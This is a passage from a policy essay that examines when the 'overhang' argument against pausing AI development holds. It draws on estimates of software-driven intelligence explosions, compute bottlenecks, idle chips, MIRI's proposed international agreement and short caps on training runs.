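where g is the initial growth rate of software efficiency. If methods improve tenfold a year at the start, g is about 2.3. The wait is then about ten months if r is 1.9 and 2.3 years if r is 1.2. If methods improve only threefold a year, the same values of r give 1.7 and 4.9 years.

Those two values of r are the lowest and highest central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three subfields of AI research. They say the estimates are very uncertain, and that a tenfold speed-up would take about a year and a half to reach if nothing else got in the way. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

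AI does not yet do all the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. But planning was a minimal part of their output, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

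In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

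Sceptics emphasise that these results fall far short of forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside companies. METR's benchmark would lead people to expect lengths 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured, and Naam says the gap is growing. This is good evidence against an explosion already under way, but weaker evidence about whether one will start, because the share of work that AI can do is rising quickly. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

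Compute might still limit the process, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such an explosion requires AI labour to substitute well for research compute. Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally to research, and the AI workforce grows a hundredfold while the chips for experiments stay the same. Research output then grows about 30-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2, which means labour replaces experiments fairly easily, but slightly less than doubles if the elasticity is 0.5.

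Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that no software explosion is possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considers compute the best objection to such an explosion, but thinks it may not stop one until the late stages. Training time is another obstacle. A large run can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its initial training.

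If compute is the main limit on research, the overhang argument regains much of its force, because the AI researchers are short of chips, which pile up during a pause. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as many chips for experiments would raise research output about ninefold. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase would raise it only 1.4-fold, though the chips' owners could also use them to run more AI researchers.

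If research can take off on existing chips, the case for accelerating fails, because using up spare compute would not slow the takeoff and better models would start it sooner. The argument against pausing is weaker too, because a rebound can't remove more late time than there would have been. If L late years would have remained, each worth w early years, a pause can at most replace them all with the same number of early years, a loss equivalent to (w − 1)L early years. With w at 3, that is six early years if three late years would have remained, but only half an early year if three months would have. Late time that scarce might be worth more, but even at w = 5 the loss could not exceed one early year.

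This limit concerns only time. A takeoff that begins with more chips could also go further before anyone stops it, so chips built during a pause would still add some danger.

### Chips that a finished training run frees

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an overhang of copies after each training run, and a rough calculation gives its size. By a common rule of thumb, each token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations per parameter in training and two when the finished model processes or produces it. Chips that spent three months training a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 30 trillion in the next three months. If each copy produced 50 tokens a second without a break, the chips could run about 77,000 copies. The real number would be lower, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. A larger run that used more data in the same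 three months would need more chips, which could then run even more copies.

These copies matter most once they can do expert research. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers if models capable of this research cost about as much to run as today's models.

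This kind of overhang appears at any pace of development, so racing can't remove it. A pause may enlarge it but doesn't create it, so opponents can count only the increase against a pause. If the stock of chips grew fivefold during the pause, the first dangerous model would start with five times as many copies. That might make takeoff much faster, though probably by less than a factor of five, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some of the work has to be done in order.

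### Restraint that covers research and chips, or has no scheduled end

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Without the research ban, better methods would steadily weaken the limit on training, and the MIRI team fears that one large discovery could undermine it with little warning. If inspectors could enforce the research ban, better methods would stop accumulating, and the overhang argument's premise that inputs keep growing during a pause would partly fail.

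Chips could still accumulate under the agreement, which would track them and monitor their use but let people keep existing chips and run current AI on them. To remove the premise completely, governments would also have to restrict chip-making.

The agreement has no scheduled end, which addresses the overhang argument's other premises. Countries might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. If a single supervised project took over, it would have no rivals and no reason to use every available chip at once.

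The agreement could still break down. The MIRI team acknowledges that a country that defied it might build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. A sudden end to the restraint, which the overhang argument assumes, is therefore possible but not certain. If the chance of collapse were 3% a year, for example, the chance of a collapse within twenty years would be about 46%. That is a serious risk, but people would usually have had many extra years before it happened.

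None of this counts against accelerating if there is no agreement to halt AI development worldwide. Someone could think a worldwide halt is the best policy and that racing is the second best, as long as they accept the other premises of the case for racing.

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, worries that a pause may not end. People can foresee the jump in AI capabilities that would follow a pause, and the jump grows as the pause continues, so governments may be afraid to lift the pause and may keep extending it. Or they may lift it so slowly that it has much the same effect as a permanent ban. He put the chance of indefinite legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. As a precedent, he cites Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government intended to last three months but which became part of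 a plan to abandon nuclear power. He fears that a ban lasting decades would deprive people of enormous benefits and might require a worldwide police state.

Barnett's worry that a pause could become permanent and the overhang argument can't both apply in full to the same pause. If fear of a sudden jump in capabilities keeps the pause in force, the jump doesn't happen. An opponent of pausing can reasonably fear both outcomes, but has to divide the probability between them. Someone who expects a sudden end with 40% probability and permanence with 60% can count only 40% of the harm from a jump. Someone who fears an overhang should also want the pause to end very slowly, which Barnett counts among the bad outcomes.

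### Dangerous AI that would have arrived during the pause

The overhang argument is most plausible when dangerous AI is far off, because a pause would then end long before dangerous AI would have arrived. In late 2026, it is less clear that dangerous AI is far off. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

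Suppose that without a pause, dangerous AI would arrive in mid-2029, and that the time from the start of 2027 until then consists of a year and a half of early time followed by one late year. Governments pause AI at the start of 2027, and developers catch up overnight when the pause ends, which is the worst case for a pause.

| Length of the pause | Early years with the pause | The pause is better if w is below |
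|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 5 | 3.5 |

A pause that ends just after the arrival date can still do harm, because it replaces a valuable late year with an early one. The longer the pause runs past that date, the harder it is to defend the premise that the rebound outweighs the time gained. Readers who expect dangerous AI in the 2040s can ignore the table, and those who agree with Naam may want to move its dates back.

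An early arrival date also weakens the argument for accelerating, because little early time is left to exchange. Once late time has begun, a one-year speed-up only removes s late years, a loss of sw. People who think researchers can already learn most of what they need to know from today's models should therefore not favor racing, even if they once did.

### From one project to a whole industry

Someone deciding whether to work on a particular technique can reasonably treat the rest of the industry as fixed. Whatever they decide, chip factories will produce the same number of chips, investors will spend about the same amount, and somebody else will probably find the technique soon. Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF concerned an individual decision of this kind. A law that binds every developer changes the rest of the industry, so lawmakers can't treat it as fixed.

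Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the same method, each is equally likely to find it in any given week, and together they would need a year on average. If one stops looking, the search takes about six weeks longer on average. If five stop, it takes an extra year. If all ten stop, nobody finds the method. The delay grows faster than the number of laboratories that stop, so multiplying one laboratory's effect by ten underestimates the effect of all ten stopping. It would be a bigger mistake to conclude from one laboratory's small effect that all ten can achieve little together.

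The overhang argument assumes that inputs grow regardless of what developers do, which is false for a whole industry. A single project has almost no effect on chip orders, but a broad pause would reduce them and an industry-wide race would increase them. The arguments against pausing and for speeding up therefore both become weaker as more developers pause or speed up.

For a country, the ability to catch up quickly can be an advantage. The MIRI team thinks that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. More compute means more AI researchers and more experiments, so a country that kept its chips through a slowdown could speed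 up again if a rival came close. An American official might see those chips as insurance, but for the world they are an overhang. The more chips each country keeps in reserve, the faster a race would go if one started.

### A short cap on the largest training runs

The argument against pausing is strongest when governments limit only the largest training runs, for a year or two, while chips and methods keep improving and budgets keep growing. Under a short cap, investors would have little reason to leave and chip-makers would still have orders to fill. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would be nearly five times as large after two years. Epoch AI also expects each further tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to projects. This would slow the build-up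 of compute during a long pause but hardly affect a short one.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that under a cap on large runs, much of the compute would go into experiments that improve methods. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures cover only one week and part of one company's work.

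Lifland estimates that the six-week delay Anthropic announced for its next large training run would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. On that estimate, d is between 0.05 and 0.07, so such a delay would do harm at any w above about 1.08 if the catching up happens in late time. If the catching up ends while models are still about as strong as today's, little late time is lost. A cap is therefore most dangerous when it expires at the point where much stronger models come within reach.

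A limited measure can avoid this weakness. Lifland also estimates the effect of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. The time between the two would grow by roughly six weeks to three months, so the rule would lengthen the most valuable period.

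Even where the overhang argument is a good reason to oppose a cap, it gives only limited support to acceleration. In Larsen and Dean's example of how a company might divide its compute, only 7% is idle. A company that wanted to go much faster would have to divert chips from serving customers or buy new ones, and new chips could leave a larger overhang than before.

| Condition | Premise that weakens | Argument against pausing | Argument for accelerating |
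|---|---|---|---|
| Small gains bring sudden power | Progress would otherwise be gradual | Weaker | Fails |
| AI research takes off on existing chips | Progress would otherwise be gradual | Weaker, unless compute limits research | Fails, unless compute limits research |
| Finished training runs free chips for copies | Steady use prevents an overhang | Only the extra copies count | Mostly fails |
| Restraint covers research and chips | Inputs keep growing | Fails if the limits hold | Unaffected |
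| Restraint has no scheduled end | The pause ends | Only the risk of collapse remains | Unaffected |
| Dangerous AI would arrive during the pause | The rebound outweighs the time gained | Fails if the pause is long enough | Much weaker |
| The policy covers a whole industry | Inputs grow regardless | Weaker | Weaker |
| A short cap covers only the largest runs | None | Strong, if it expires near late time | Supports using idle chips, but not adding more |
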